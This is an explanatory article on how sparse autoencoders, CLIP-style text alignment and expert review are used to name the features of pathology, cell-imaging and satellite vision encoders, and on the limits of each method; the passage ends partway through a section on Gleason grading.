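# Interpreting scientific and medical vision models whose concepts general image-text models lack

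## Why do general image-text models fail to name what specialist vision encoders detect?

A vision encoder is a network that turns all or part of an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use instead of the pixels. A vision foundation model is a vision encoder trained on a very large image collection, usually without labels, so that others can reuse it for many tasks. Pathology, cell biology and Earth observation each have several. A small classifier can use their embeddings to grade a tumour or map crops, but the individual numbers come with no description, so they give little help to a scientist who wants to know which pattern drove a prediction.

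The usual tool for describing images in words is CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. General CLIP, trained on web images, does well on everyday photographs, fairly well on aerial pictures, and badly on stained tissue. Some encoders can't be used with it directly. The text-alignment bottleneck is the difficulty of describing a vision model's features in words when the model wasn't trained with text, or when the available aligned model lacks the right words. It has several causes, which need different solutions.

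### Encoders that learn from images alone

*UNI2-h*, from MahmoodLab at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, is a widely downloaded specialist encoder for pathology. According to its model card, the lab cut more than 200 million image tiles from over 350,000 slides. Some slides have the routine pink-and-purple stain (haematoxylin and eosin, or H&E), and others have an antibody stain that marks a chosen protein. The encoder returns 1,536 numbers per tile.

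The training recipe, DINOv2, needs no captions or diagnoses. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive differently cropped views of the same tile, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. A second loss penalises any mismatch between their outputs for patches blanked out in the student's view. A third term keeps the embeddings of different tiles from bunching together. Pathology researchers often leave the encoder frozen and train only a simple classifier on its embeddings. According to the paper on the original UNI, *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), DINOv2 was chosen because it suits this use better than rival methods that perform well only after full retraining.

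In Cell Painting, a laboratory protocol, fluorescent dyes stain several parts of the cell at once and a microscope records the image as a stack of channels. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2025) studies two masked autoencoders trained on such images, many of them of cells in which CRISPR had knocked out a gene. Each input is a crop of 256 by 256 pixels in six channels, divided into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Training hides some of the patches, and the network has to reconstruct them from the rest. The smaller encoder represents each crop with 1,024 numbers and the larger with 1,664.

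The input to Tessera, a satellite encoder from the University of Cambridge and partners, is hardly a picture at all. Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *TESSERA*, take a single 10-metre pixel of land and follow it through a calendar year, in the optical measurements of the Sentinel-2 satellites and the radar of Sentinel-1. They trained on about 800 million of these pixel histories, from 2017 to 2024. From each history they draw two random samples of 40 usable dates. The two samples come from the same place but rarely contain the same days, and the Barlow Twins loss pushes their embeddings together:

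$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

$C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch of pixels, between entry $i$ of one sample's vector and entry $j$ of the other's. The first sum is smallest when each entry matches across the two samples. The second sum grows when two different entries carry the same information, and $\lambda$, which Jaffer and colleagues set to 0.005, sets the relative weight of the two sums. During training, an extra network expands the vectors to 16,384 entries before the loss is applied. After training, the team discards this network and keeps 128 numbers per pixel per year.

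None of these training signals includes text. Tessera's embedding may well separate two crops because their leaves come out in different weeks, but the model learned to do so without crop names such as "barley".

### From embeddings to features

Reading an embedding number by number rarely works. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the 64 numbers of AlphaEarth, Google's satellite embedding, against published maps of land cover and similar properties. They sorted the map classes into 20 groups, such as water or cropland, and found that a typical number tracked 12 of them. Researchers call such a number polysemantic because it responds to several concepts, whereas a monosemantic feature responds to one concept that a person can recognise.

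A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to get from the former to the latter. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, the dictionary. A feature is one entry of the dictionary together with its activation, the strength with which the SAE uses that entry for a given input. For an embedding $x$, a common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

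The matrix $W_{enc}$ gives every dictionary entry a score for this input. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all others to zero, which leaves the sparse list $z$. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions themselves. Each surviving score multiplies its direction, and their sum, plus an offset $b$, is the rebuilt embedding $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the reconstruction loss small:

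$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

In a two-dimensional example, a dictionary has three unit-length directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores an embedding by its dot product with each direction, with the offsets set to zero. The embedding (1.2, 1.6) then scores 1.2 on the first direction, 1.6 on the second, and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 on the third. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the 2.0. The rebuilt embedding is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), the same as the original, so the loss is zero.

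Without the diagonal direction, the best single choice would be (0, 1) with score 1.6, which rebuilds (0, 1.6) and leaves a squared error of 1.2² = 1.44. So if many embeddings lie along that diagonal, placing a direction there reduces the training error. This is how a recurring pattern in the data gets its own feature. The dictionary has more entries than the embedding has numbers (three against two in the example), so it can hold many such patterns even though each input uses only a few.

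Real dictionaries are far larger. Benson and colleagues gave their main models 1,024 entries, with about 16 active per pixel, for embeddings of 64 or 128 numbers. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used 24,576 entries. Instead of a TopK rule, they added a penalty on the total activation to the loss, which also drives most activations to zero. When Donhauser and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on their microscopy embeddings, 7,640 of 8,192 entries almost never became active, and this wasted capacity was one reason they switched to a modified dictionary method.

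This procedure uses no text. Its output is a list of numbered features with their activation strengths, such as 2.0 for feature 3. To find out what feature 3 responds to, researchers rank the images in a collection by how strongly they activate it and look at the top ones. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* that SAEs on pathology encoders also produce unlabelled directions, which a pathologist has to annotate afterwards.

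A feature that responds to only a few classes doesn't prove that the SAE has found something real. Benson and colleagues ran a control with a dictionary of random directions that stayed fixed during training. Each of its features still responded to few map classes, as in the trained SAEs. The learned dictionaries did reconstruct the embedding better, and on AlphaEarth they left one-eighth as much variance unexplained. The sparsity rule alone can therefore make features selective, which is worth remembering before naming a feature from a clean set of example images.

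### How CLIP attaches a phrase to an image

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose outputs have the same length. Its training set, as *Fusing Pixels and Genes* (2026) notes in describing the models it compares, held 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training goes through the pairs in batches. For a batch of $B$ pairs it computes the similarity of every image with every caption,

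$$S_{ij} = \frac{\cos(v_i, t_j)}{\tau}$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $t_j$ that of caption $j$, and $\tau$ a constant that sharpens the differences. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The loss then treats each image as a multiple-choice question with $B$ captions as the options, and each caption as a question with $B$ images:

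$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}}\right]$$

Training moves matching images and texts closer together and mismatched ones further apart. This produces text alignment, which means that images and text share one embedding space, so a phrase can be compared directly with an image.

To name a feature, researchers collect the images on which it is strongest and pass them through CLIP's image encoder. They also pass a concept bank, a fixed list of phrases, through the text encoder. The phrase with the highest average cosine similarity to the images becomes the label. In *Beyond Templates*, Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues (2026) score whole satellite scenes this way. They write each class in several wordings ("an overhead image of a ...") and average the text embeddings, so that no single phrasing determines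 the result.

This procedure always ranks some phrase first, even if the right phrase is missing from the bank or CLIP's text encoder embeds it poorly, and nothing in the ranking shows that the top phrase is wrong. Lazard and colleagues found that in pathology image-text models, many unrelated concepts have high similarity to the same image, and the number of spurious matches grows with the vocabulary. They address this with a sparse decomposition over phrases.

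CLIP's loss also limits what the model learns, because it rewards only distinctions that help tell one caption from another. If web captions for tissue images are mostly variants of "histology slide", the loss doesn't reward the model for distinguishing connective tissue from smooth muscle, however different they look.

### An encoder with no join to text

A feature from a scientific encoder can go unnamed for at least three reasons, though people often say only that the model "isn't aligned with text". The encoder's space may not be connected to text at all. A model that connects the two may exist but lack the field's terms. Or nobody may have a word for the pattern.

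The plainest reason is that encoders such as UNI2-h and Tessera have no built-in link to text. A feature of UNI2-h is a direction in a 1,536-dimensional space where phrases have no position. CLIP can label the feature from its strongest tiles, but the label then depends on how CLIP encodes those tiles. This is harder with Tessera because its input is a year of optical and radar readings, while an aerial photograph of the same place shows one day of that year and no radar. AlphaEarth, another satellite encoder, is an exception, because its training aligned its embedding with text as well as with many satellite and climate records.

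Many encoders lack a link to text because captions are scarce. The table of pathology encoders in *DaX* (2026) lists 3.1 million whole slides for Virchow2, another DINOv2 model, and every slide yields thousands of tiles. By comparison, CONCH was trained on 1.17 million image-caption pairs and PLIP on 208,414. Both are domain vision-language models, meaning image-text models trained on captions or reports from one field.

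A vision encoder and a language model that were trained separately can be aligned afterwards. *ReLATE* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) does this with the original UNI encoder and PubMedBERT, a language model for biomedical text, keeping both frozen. It adds a set of movable reference points, called anchors, to each model's embedding space. Image patches are compared with the image anchors by cosine similarity, and words with the text anchors. These similarities are combined into two lists of equal length, one for the image and one for the text, with one entry per anchor. The patches or words most similar to an anchor count most in its entry. Training moves only the anchors, using the same contrastive loss as CLIP on 220,318 pathology image-text pairs.

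On CRC100K, a test with nine types of colorectal tissue, the joined pair reached 85.6% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) without training on the test's labels. In the same comparison, CONCH reached 79.1% and MUSK, another pathology image-text model, 79.9%. UNI was trained without captions, so its embeddings must already have distinguished the tissue types, but it had no way to attach names to them. The joining method matters a good deal, since four others, given the same frozen encoders and the same pairs, scored between 41.4% and 74.8%. On the other two histology tests, the lead over the best pathology model was about one point or less, which is smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

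Connecting a vision encoder to text after training also cannot supply concepts the encoder did not learn. Stevens and colleagues compared SAE features from CLIP with features from DINOv2 trained on ordinary images. In CLIP they found a Brazil feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the national flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu. They found no comparable feature in DINOv2. The closest candidate responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in a large photo collection were of lamps. The comparison suggests that text shapes which features exist, though it doesn't isolate the effect of captions because the two models also differ in their training images. It also suggests that a few well-chosen examples can make a lamp feature look like a Brazil feature.

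### A joined model without the field's words

Another result from Kim and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of vocabulary. Outside pathology, they joined DINOv2 to a general language model using 82,783 captioned everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The joined model correctly named 94.7% of the objects in STL10, a standard test, but only 17.0% of the textures in a texture test. None of the four rival methods reached 18% on textures. Kim and colleagues attribute the low texture scores to the captions, which seldom mention textures. The texture test is also harder because it has more classes, but both tests used the same image encoder, joined to the language model in the same way.

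General CLIP is in a similar position with tissue. The table compares it with one domain model per field, on tests where the model must pick the right class name for an image with no task-specific training. The histology rows come from Kim and colleagues and show balanced accuracy, with CONCH as the domain model. The aerial and satellite rows come from Baltzi and colleagues and show plain accuracy. Their domain model is GeoRSCLIP, a CLIP adapted to remote sensing, and it is the same size as the general model. Both evaluations are from 2026.

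| Test | Task | General CLIP (%) | Domain model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC100K | Colorectal tissue types | 27.1 | 79.1 | 52.0 |
| SICAP | Gleason grades in prostate tissue | 20.2 | 35.0 | 14.8 |
| LC25000 | Lung and colon tissue | 27.7 | 92.9 | 65.2 |
| EuroSAT | Land use from Sentinel-2 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| AID | Aerial scenes | 69.4 | 76.9 | 7.5 |
| RESISC45 | Aerial scenes | 71.6 | 73.9 | 2.3 |
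| Mean of 12 aerial and satellite tests | Mixed | 66.4 | 71.3 | 4.9 |

Guessing among CRC100K's nine classes would give about 11%, so general CLIP can pick up some differences between tissues, but too weakly to name anything reliably. PLIP gives the best indication of how much captions contribute, because it started from CLIP's own weights and was only trained further, on about 208,000 pathology images and texts from Twitter. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it scored 67.4% on CRC100K, forty points above CLIP. That gain does not measure vocabulary alone, because the further training changed the image encoder as well as the text encoder, and better image features for tissue would also raise the score.

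The satellite gap is much smaller and less consistent. In figures from Baltzi and colleagues, the large version of RemoteCLIP, a model adapted to remote sensing, averages 64.9%, below general CLIP of the same size, although they write that adapted models consistently beat general ones. RemoteCLIP scores fifteen points higher than CLIP on AID and twenty points lower on EuroSAT, as one would expect if its training captions resembled some test sets much more than others. Newer general models have also narrowed the gap. MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on a differently selected web collection, averages 68.6%, and Google's SigLIP2 averages 68.3%.

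In a separate evaluation, *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026), GeoRSCLIP also scored 5 to 12 points higher than general CLIP of the same size on four scene tests, including AID.

Scoring details explain some of these differences. When Baltzi and colleagues replaced their short templates with richer class descriptions written by a language model, general CLIP's average fell from 66.4% to 63.7%. They then subtracted the average image embedding from every image before the comparison, which removes whatever all the images have in common, and CLIP rose to 68.5%. This subtraction added no new words, yet it raised CLIP's score by nearly five points, as much as the average gap between CLIP and GeoRSCLIP. GeoRSCLIP also improves with the same subtraction, to 74.1%, so the gap stays roughly the same.

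I expect the gap on satellite images to be small for a simpler reason, judging by the tests, which ask about scenes that web captions already describe in ordinary words.

The datasets support this. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) observes that most of the common ones consist of aerial colour pictures. EuroSAT originally had 13 Sentinel-2 bands, but an ordinary CLIP model can use only three. The pictures show familiar things, such as airports and harbours, from above. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well general CLIP can name patterns in radar echoes or a field's seasonal changes, which make up Tessera's input. It can probably name fewer of those than the table suggests.

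### Patterns for which no word exists

Better captions would not help if nobody has described the pattern. Donhauser and colleagues raise this worry about SAEs in general, because the earlier successes relied on some form of text supervision and came from text, games and natural images, where people already had names for most of what a model might detect. Microscopy encoders detect differences between cell images that even experts find very hard to interpret. In pathology, classifiers can predict molecular properties of a tumour from an H&E slide even where pathologists do not know what the visible sign is. Lazard and colleagues list 26 molecular prediction tasks whose visible correlates remain largely uncharacterised.

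It is hard to say how common such patterns are. Of the AlphaEarth features that Benson and colleagues tested, 88% matched at most one of the 20 groups of map classes, and most matched none. An unmatched feature may still have a name, because the published maps cover far fewer concepts than geographers have words for. A feature that follows a particular irrigation practice, for example, would match none of the groups. The control with random directions also produced features that matched few groups or none, so some of the unmatched features may correspond to nothing worth naming.

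Low scores can also wrongly suggest that words are missing. In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, every model and joining method scored below 40% on SICAP, even though Gleason grades are pathologists' standard terms for describing prostate cancer. Kim and colleagues suspect that captions describe the fine differences between grades inconsistently, so the training pairs fail to tie the terms to the tissue. Similarity scores can't show whether a term is missing or just poorly tied to the images, but a pathologist can often tell by looking at the feature's strongest tiles.

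## What happens when experts name features from example images?

A pathologist who sees twenty tiles crowded with lymphocytes, which are small immune cells with round dark nuclei, can name what the tiles share without an image-text model. Expert naming therefore works for any encoder, whether or not its training included text. However, it takes the expert's time, and the name can depend heavily on which images the expert saw.

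### From a ranked list to a name

After training the SAE, researchers run it on a second set of images, ideally from other patients, and record each feature's activation on every image. They drop features that never activate. For each remaining feature, a program assembles a panel of the images with the highest activations, say sixteen, and a specialist writes down what they have in common.

A specialist shown a panel of example images may name the feature, for example "spindle cells", or reject the panel because the images share nothing visible. Sometimes the images clearly belong together but no term fits. Studies that report the share of monosemantic features can count such a panel as a success because it shows one pattern, but a share of named features would leave it out. The two figures can differ a lot for patterns that pathologists rarely describe.

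### Checking features against cell counts

PathAI, which makes AI software for pathology, was early to analyse a pathology encoder in this way. Its first analysis, in 2024, found that weighted sums of the embedding's numbers predicted the size, shape, colour and orientation of cell nuclei, while individual numbers each reflected several cell properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separated these properties further. In *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), the company's researchers report that single SAE features correlate strongly with the counts of single cell types, such as plasma cells or lymphocytes.

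Correlating a feature with cell counts tests its name more widely than a panel of example images does, because the correlation includes tiles where the feature is weak or absent. The panel shows only the tiles where it is strongest. If a "lymphocyte" feature did not activate on half of the lymphocyte-rich tiles, the correlation would drop even though every tile in the panel still matched the name.

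The PathAI team also looked for the same features in an encoder trained without labels on natural images and did not find them. This control suggests that the cell-type features come from the pathology training, rather than from applying an SAE to any encoder that receives stained tissue. The features also carried over to a dataset from outside the training domain.

The 2025 paper is more cautious about how clean the features are. It describes limitations of SAEs and says that complete monosemanticity needs more work. A feature could follow lymphocytes on most tiles and still respond to something else, and the correlation would stay high if that other response were rare. Cell counts can also be used to name features only for things somebody has already counted. Methods that train features to match expert annotations from the start share this limit.

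### Two pathologists and a colorectal dictionary

In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) built an open-source tool for inspecting SAE features and tested it in a blinded study with two pathologists. They used embeddings from the original UNI encoder, applied to SPIDER-colorectal, a collection of colorectal tissue images with diagnostic labels. The SAE dictionary has 49,152 features, of which 250 are active on each tile, according to the model card, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*.

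The tool ranks features by how well they pick out a diagnostic class, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Tiles are listed from highest to lowest activation. At each point in the list, precision is the share of tiles so far that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's tiles already found. If four tiles are ordered tumour, other, tumour, other, precision for the tumour class is 1 at the first tumour tile and 2/3 at the second. A common way of computing the area averages these two values, giving 0.83. If both tumour tiles came first, the score would be 1.

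Histoscope used this class selectivity to label features as monosemantic or polysemantic. The pathologists agreed with all 50 monosemantic labels. They also judged 32 of the 38 features labelled polysemantic to be monosemantic, mostly because each had captured a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

The measure can mislabel a feature when its concept appears in more than one class. For example, if a feature responds only to pools of mucus, and these occur equally often in two classes, all its top tiles will show mucus but only about half will belong to each class. The AUPRC for either class then can't rise much above one half, so the tool labels the feature polysemantic even though a pathologist would see one clear concept. In these 88 cases, the tool's label agreed with the pathologists 56 times, while calling every feature monosemantic would have agreed 82 times. The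 label did carry some information, since the six features that the pathologists did not judge monosemantic were all ones the tool had labeled polysemantic. If the label were unrelated to the pathologists' verdicts, that would happen about once in 200 times.

*Histoscope* reports a lower overall figure, with the pathologists judging 82% of panels monosemantic. The two groups together give 82 of 88, or 93%, so the overall figure must include other panels or count the answers differently. The figures would match if there were 100 panels in total and the pathologists accepted none of the 12 outside the two groups.

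All these figures measure coherence. If two pathologists agreed that a panel shows one pattern, but one called it "mucin" and the other "loose stroma", both answers would still count towards the 82%. The released model files don't include the pathologists' responses, so readers can't use them to calculate how often the two raters agreed on a name. The study is good evidence that most of the inspected features look coherent to a specialist, but much weaker evidence that specialists would give them the same names.

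### Blood cells, patch by patch

A tissue tile contains many cells, so it is hard to tell which part of the image a feature responds to. Blood smears are simpler because software can cut out one cell per image. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DinoBloom-B, a foundation model for blood-cell images, using 41,906 single-cell images of 18 cell types. DinoBloom-B divides each image into 256 patches and returns 768 numbers for each patch and another 768 for the whole image. The SAE has 49,152 features and penalizes total activation.

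Because the SAE works on patches, it can show where in a cell a feature is active. Dasdelen and colleagues took one patch containing eosinophilic granules, the coarse grains that fill a type of white blood cell, and kept its two strongest features that were not active on every image. The same two features marked the same kind of granules in images from other laboratories, and in bone marrow as well as blood. Showing where a feature is active is more specific than showing a panel of whole images, in which the nucleus, the granules or the cell's outline could each explain why the images were chosen.

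For the expert check, Dasdelen and colleagues searched five datasets for the images that activated each feature most strongly. A feature that only tracks one laboratory's stain would be unlikely to produce a consistent set of images across all five. The team limited the check to features with high average activation, about 2,900 of the 49,152, divided these into ten clusters and drew five from each. A cytomorphologist (a specialist in the appearance of cells) with about 15 years of experience reviewed the resulting 50. The researchers write that the review confirmed various morphologically relevant features, but they do not say how many of the 50 passed.

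They do give counts for a harder task. For each of 189 patients, they recorded the average number of patches per cell image on which each feature was active. They then compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and selected the 50 features most elevated in each. Experts judged whether these features showed something a cytomorphologist would recognise as specific to the disease.

For the subtype with the CBFB::MYH11 gene fusion, the experts recognised 32 of the 50 features. Many of these showed large precursor cells with segmented nuclei and vacuoles, small bubbles in the cell body. For the PML::RARA subtype, they recognised only 10. The experts did not consistently recognise a higher share of the features with the largest differences. Among the top ten, they recognised five for CBFB::MYH11 and four for PML::RARA.

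A feature can fail this test and still be easy to name. A feature for ordinary red blood cells, for example, would be specific to neither disease. The other 58 features may therefore include nameable but unspecific patterns, signs that cytomorphologists don't use, and accidental differences between the patients in the two groups, and the experts' answers aren't enough to tell which features are which.

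A simple logistic regression on the feature counts from the same patient records reached a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83 across the leukaemia subtypes and healthy donors. This was about as good as an earlier deep-learning system. The features therefore retain most of the information needed for the diagnosis, even though the experts recognised fewer than half of those that best separated the two subtypes.

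### What the strongest images leave out

A panel of example images is a very small and unusual sample of a feature's activity. In a collection of 154 million tiles, a feature that is active on 0.1% of them responds to about 154,000, so a panel of 20 shows one in 7,700. All 20 come from the feature's strongest responses. At lower strengths the feature may respond to something else, much as the supposed Brazil feature in DINOv2 turned out to respond most strongly to lamps.

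The images on the panel also have more than one thing in common. A tile of tissue 128 micrometres wide can contain tumour cells, lymphocytes, connective tissue and a blood vessel. If tumours of one type usually attract lymphocytes, the tiles that activate a tumour feature most strongly will contain lymphocytes too, and a pathologist can't tell from the panel whether the feature responds to the tumour cells or the lymphocytes. The SAE in *Histoscope* represents each tile with 250 active features, so most of what the expert sees on a panel may correspond to features other than the one being named.

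Panels can look coherent even when the feature is arbitrary. A good encoder gives similar tiles similar embeddings, so the tiles furthest along a random direction may well resemble one another. Benson and colleagues tested a dictionary of random directions on satellite embeddings, and it also gave selective features. Experts should therefore see panels from random directions mixed in with the real ones, without knowing which are which. Their approval rate for the random panels would show how much of the rate for the real panels comes from the encoder and how much from the SAE.

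Testing each name on new images would also help. A second expert could receive only the name and 20 unseen tiles, ten with the feature active and ten with it inactive, and try to sort them. A name that is too broad would lead the expert to put inactive tiles in the active group. If some of the active tiles came from the middle of the feature's activation range, the test would also detect a feature that responds to something different at lower activations.

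### Raising one feature and redrawing the tissue

PICASSO, a system from the University of Washington and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is designed to separate what a panel mixes together. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained its dictionary on embeddings from Virchow2 in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. They cut about 154 million tiles from 11,603 slides of 32 cancer types and used 80% of them for training. The dictionary has 40,960 features, with 30 active per tile. About 10,000 features are active on more than 0.1% of tiles.

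With 30 active features, the SAE explains over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. Principal component analysis with 30 components and clustering with 30 clusters both explained less. The comparison with principal component analysis gives the SAE an advantage, because the SAE can use a different 30 of its 40,960 directions for each tile, while principal component analysis has to use the same 30 for all tiles. More convincingly, classifiers for several clinical tasks gave nearly the same output probabilities on the rebuilt embeddings as on the originals.

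Two board-certified pathologists first looked at the tiles where each feature was strongest and wrote a preliminary label in standard terms. For subtler features, they then looked at a series of generated images in which the feature became steadily stronger.

Changing the embedding for such a series takes only simple arithmetic. Raising feature $j$ by an amount $\delta$ adds that much of its direction $w_j$ to the rebuilt embedding:

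$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + \delta\, w_j$$

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, raising the diagonal feature from 2.0 to 3.0 while keeping all the other activations the same moves the rebuilt embedding from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.8, 2.4). Turning the new embedding back into a picture of tissue is the difficult part.

Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained a diffusion model, Emb2Img, for this. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Emb2Img follows the design of Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images from text, but uses the Virchow2 embedding in place of the text. The network uses the embedding at every step, so the tissue it generates should match the embedding.

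When the team raised a lymphocyte feature, the generated tiles filled with lymphocytes. The method was more informative for two features that strongly influenced a detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes. The strongest tiles for both features contained tumour cells and lymphocytes, as expected in a lymph node. Raising the first feature mainly increased the tumour cells, while raising the second increased both cell types. In a classifier for EGFR mutations in lung cancer, the generated images likewise distinguished a feature for whole glands and their surroundings from one for the cells lining the glands. The team also used the generated images to identify features for tissue folds, a preparation fault.

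The generated series has its own weakness. An embedding of 1,280 numbers can't determine every pixel of a tile, so Emb2Img fills in the rest with whatever usually accompanied similar embeddings in its training data. If lymphocytes usually appear with a certain kind of connective tissue, strengthening the lymphocyte feature may add that tissue to the image even though the feature doesn't encode it. The generated images can then contain the same mixture that made the panel ambiguous.

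The generator's settings may exaggerate the change. Emb2Img uses classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two estimates of the noise at each step, $\epsilon_x$ with the embedding and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without it, and combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_x - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

When $s = 1$, the result is the estimate that uses the embedding. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues set $s$ to 6.5, which multiplies the embedding's influence and pushes the image well beyond that estimate. This makes the series easier to read, but it may also make a small effect in the embedding look like a large one in the tissue.

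The generator may also be less reliable for rare patterns and extreme activations. It trained for 16,000 steps of 1,024 tiles each, about 16 million tiles in all, so a pattern present on one tile in 100,000 appeared only about 160 times. Raising an activation beyond its natural range produces an embedding that no real tile has, so the generator has to extrapolate.

Researchers can check for some of these problems by passing each generated tile back through Virchow2 and the SAE to see whether the chosen feature rose and the others stayed the same. Since Virchow2 might fail in the same ways as the generator, a separate cell-counting program would be a better test of whether the lymphocytes increased. Each image in the series should also start from the same noise, or some of the differences between images will be due to chance.

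The pathologists' expectations are harder to remove, because they had usually seen the strongest tiles and written a label before they saw the generated series. The annotators were also two of the paper's co-authors, according to its statement of contributions. A stricter design would show the series to a pathologist who had not seen those tiles and mix in series made by raising random directions.

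Gene-expression measurements, which don't depend on the generator or a pathologist's judgement, support the names of the two lymph-node features. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues compared the features with gene activity at 18,582 spots on tissue from four patient samples. The tumour-cell feature correlated most strongly with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial cells, at 0.49. The mixed feature correlated strongly with MS4A1, a marker of B cells, a type of lymphocyte. The PIGR result supports the word "epithelial" more than "tumour", but lymph nodes normally contain no epithelium, so epithelial cells found there are nearly always tumour cells.

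### How much of a dictionary do experts reach?

Training a dictionary now takes little compute. PICASSO's SAE trained in just over 14 hours on one graphics processor, and Emb2Img in almost six days on four. Specialists are the scarce resource, and Lazard and colleagues describe manual image interpretation as the bottleneck in getting from tissue patterns to hypotheses about disease.

None of these studies reports how many hours its experts spent. If a pathologist needed two minutes per panel, naming PICASSO's roughly 10,000 commonly active features would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. A second rater would double that, and the generated series would add more. A new encoder needs a new dictionary, so most of the work would have to be repeated.

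Experts have looked at only a small part of each dictionary. The 88 features for which *Histoscope* gives a breakdown are less than 0.2% of its 49,152, and the 150 selections that Dasdelen and colleagues put to experts are at most 0.3% of theirs. These percentages understate the coverage, because many features are never active. In the settings that Dasdelen and colleagues chose, 57% of the dictionary was never active. Their random sample of 50 covers just under 2% of the roughly 2,900 features with high average activation.

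The total depends on the settings. Only about 130 features passed the same activation threshold when Dasdelen and colleagues made the penalty on activation ten times stronger, while about 15,000 passed when they took the embeddings from the encoder's last layer. A claim that experts have named half of an encoder's features would therefore mean little without the settings. It would be more informative to report how much of a classifier's decision the named features account for. In PICASSO's lymph-node detector, switching off the five most influential features changed the prediction from tumour to normal in over 80% of tumour-classified images, so a pathologist trying to explain the detector's decisions could start with a handful of panels per image.

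Even if every feature had a name, the names would not distinguish all of them. The figure of PICASSO's atlas of cancer types shows fifteen named features, and "glandular tumor", "tumor with fibrosis" and "tumor in cribriform pattern" (a sieve-like arrangement of cells) each appear twice. The features in each pair may be near-duplicates, or they may differ in a way that the pathologists' term doesn't describe. Comparing their activations on the same tiles would help decide which, since the activations of duplicates should rise and fall together.

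## Can expert annotations fix the meaning of features?

A pathologist who names features from panels has to accept the dictionary as the SAE learned it. If one feature mixes tumour cells with lymphocytes, the pathologist can report the mixture but can't separate it. Alternatively, experts can first outline the structures they recognise in tissue images, and training then adjusts the dictionary until a few features predict the outlines. The names exist from the start, and researchers can reuse the outlines for the next encoder.

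Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) tried this on prostate cancer in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how much normal gland structure the tumour has kept. Gleason pattern 3 has separate, well-formed glands. Pattern 4 has glands that are poorly formed, fused or cribriform (sieve-like). Pattern 5 has hardly any glands, and its cells appear in cords, in solid groups or singly, sometimes around dead tissue (comedonecrosis).

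Captions may tie these terms too loosely to the tissue, whereas an outline ties a term to an exact place.

### From outlines to named features

Zafeiriou and colleagues started with an ordinary SAE. They cut needle biopsies into tiles 128 micrometres wide, ran them through UNI2-h and took the output of the 18th of its 24 layers, which still has separate embeddings for different parts of the tile. They averaged these into 16 tokens per tile, each of which has 1,536 numbers and covers a square 32 micrometres wide. They trained the SAE without labels on 4,048 slides. It is small, with 2,048 features compared with 24 times as many in *Histoscope*, and 48 of them are active on an average token.

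The outlines come from *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025). Three pathologists independently outlined up to nine morphologies on each of 1,015 tissue cores, which are small samples arranged in rows on one slide. They worked inside areas that other pathologists had already marked as pattern 3, 4 or 5. The three could disagree with the marked pattern, but their outlines aren't independent of the grade.

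Zafeiriou and colleagues used 812 of the cores to align the dictionary. For each token and each morphology $c$, an added classifier predicts what share of the three readers marked that morphology:

$$p_c = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_j g_{cj}\,w_{cj}\,z_j\Big)$$

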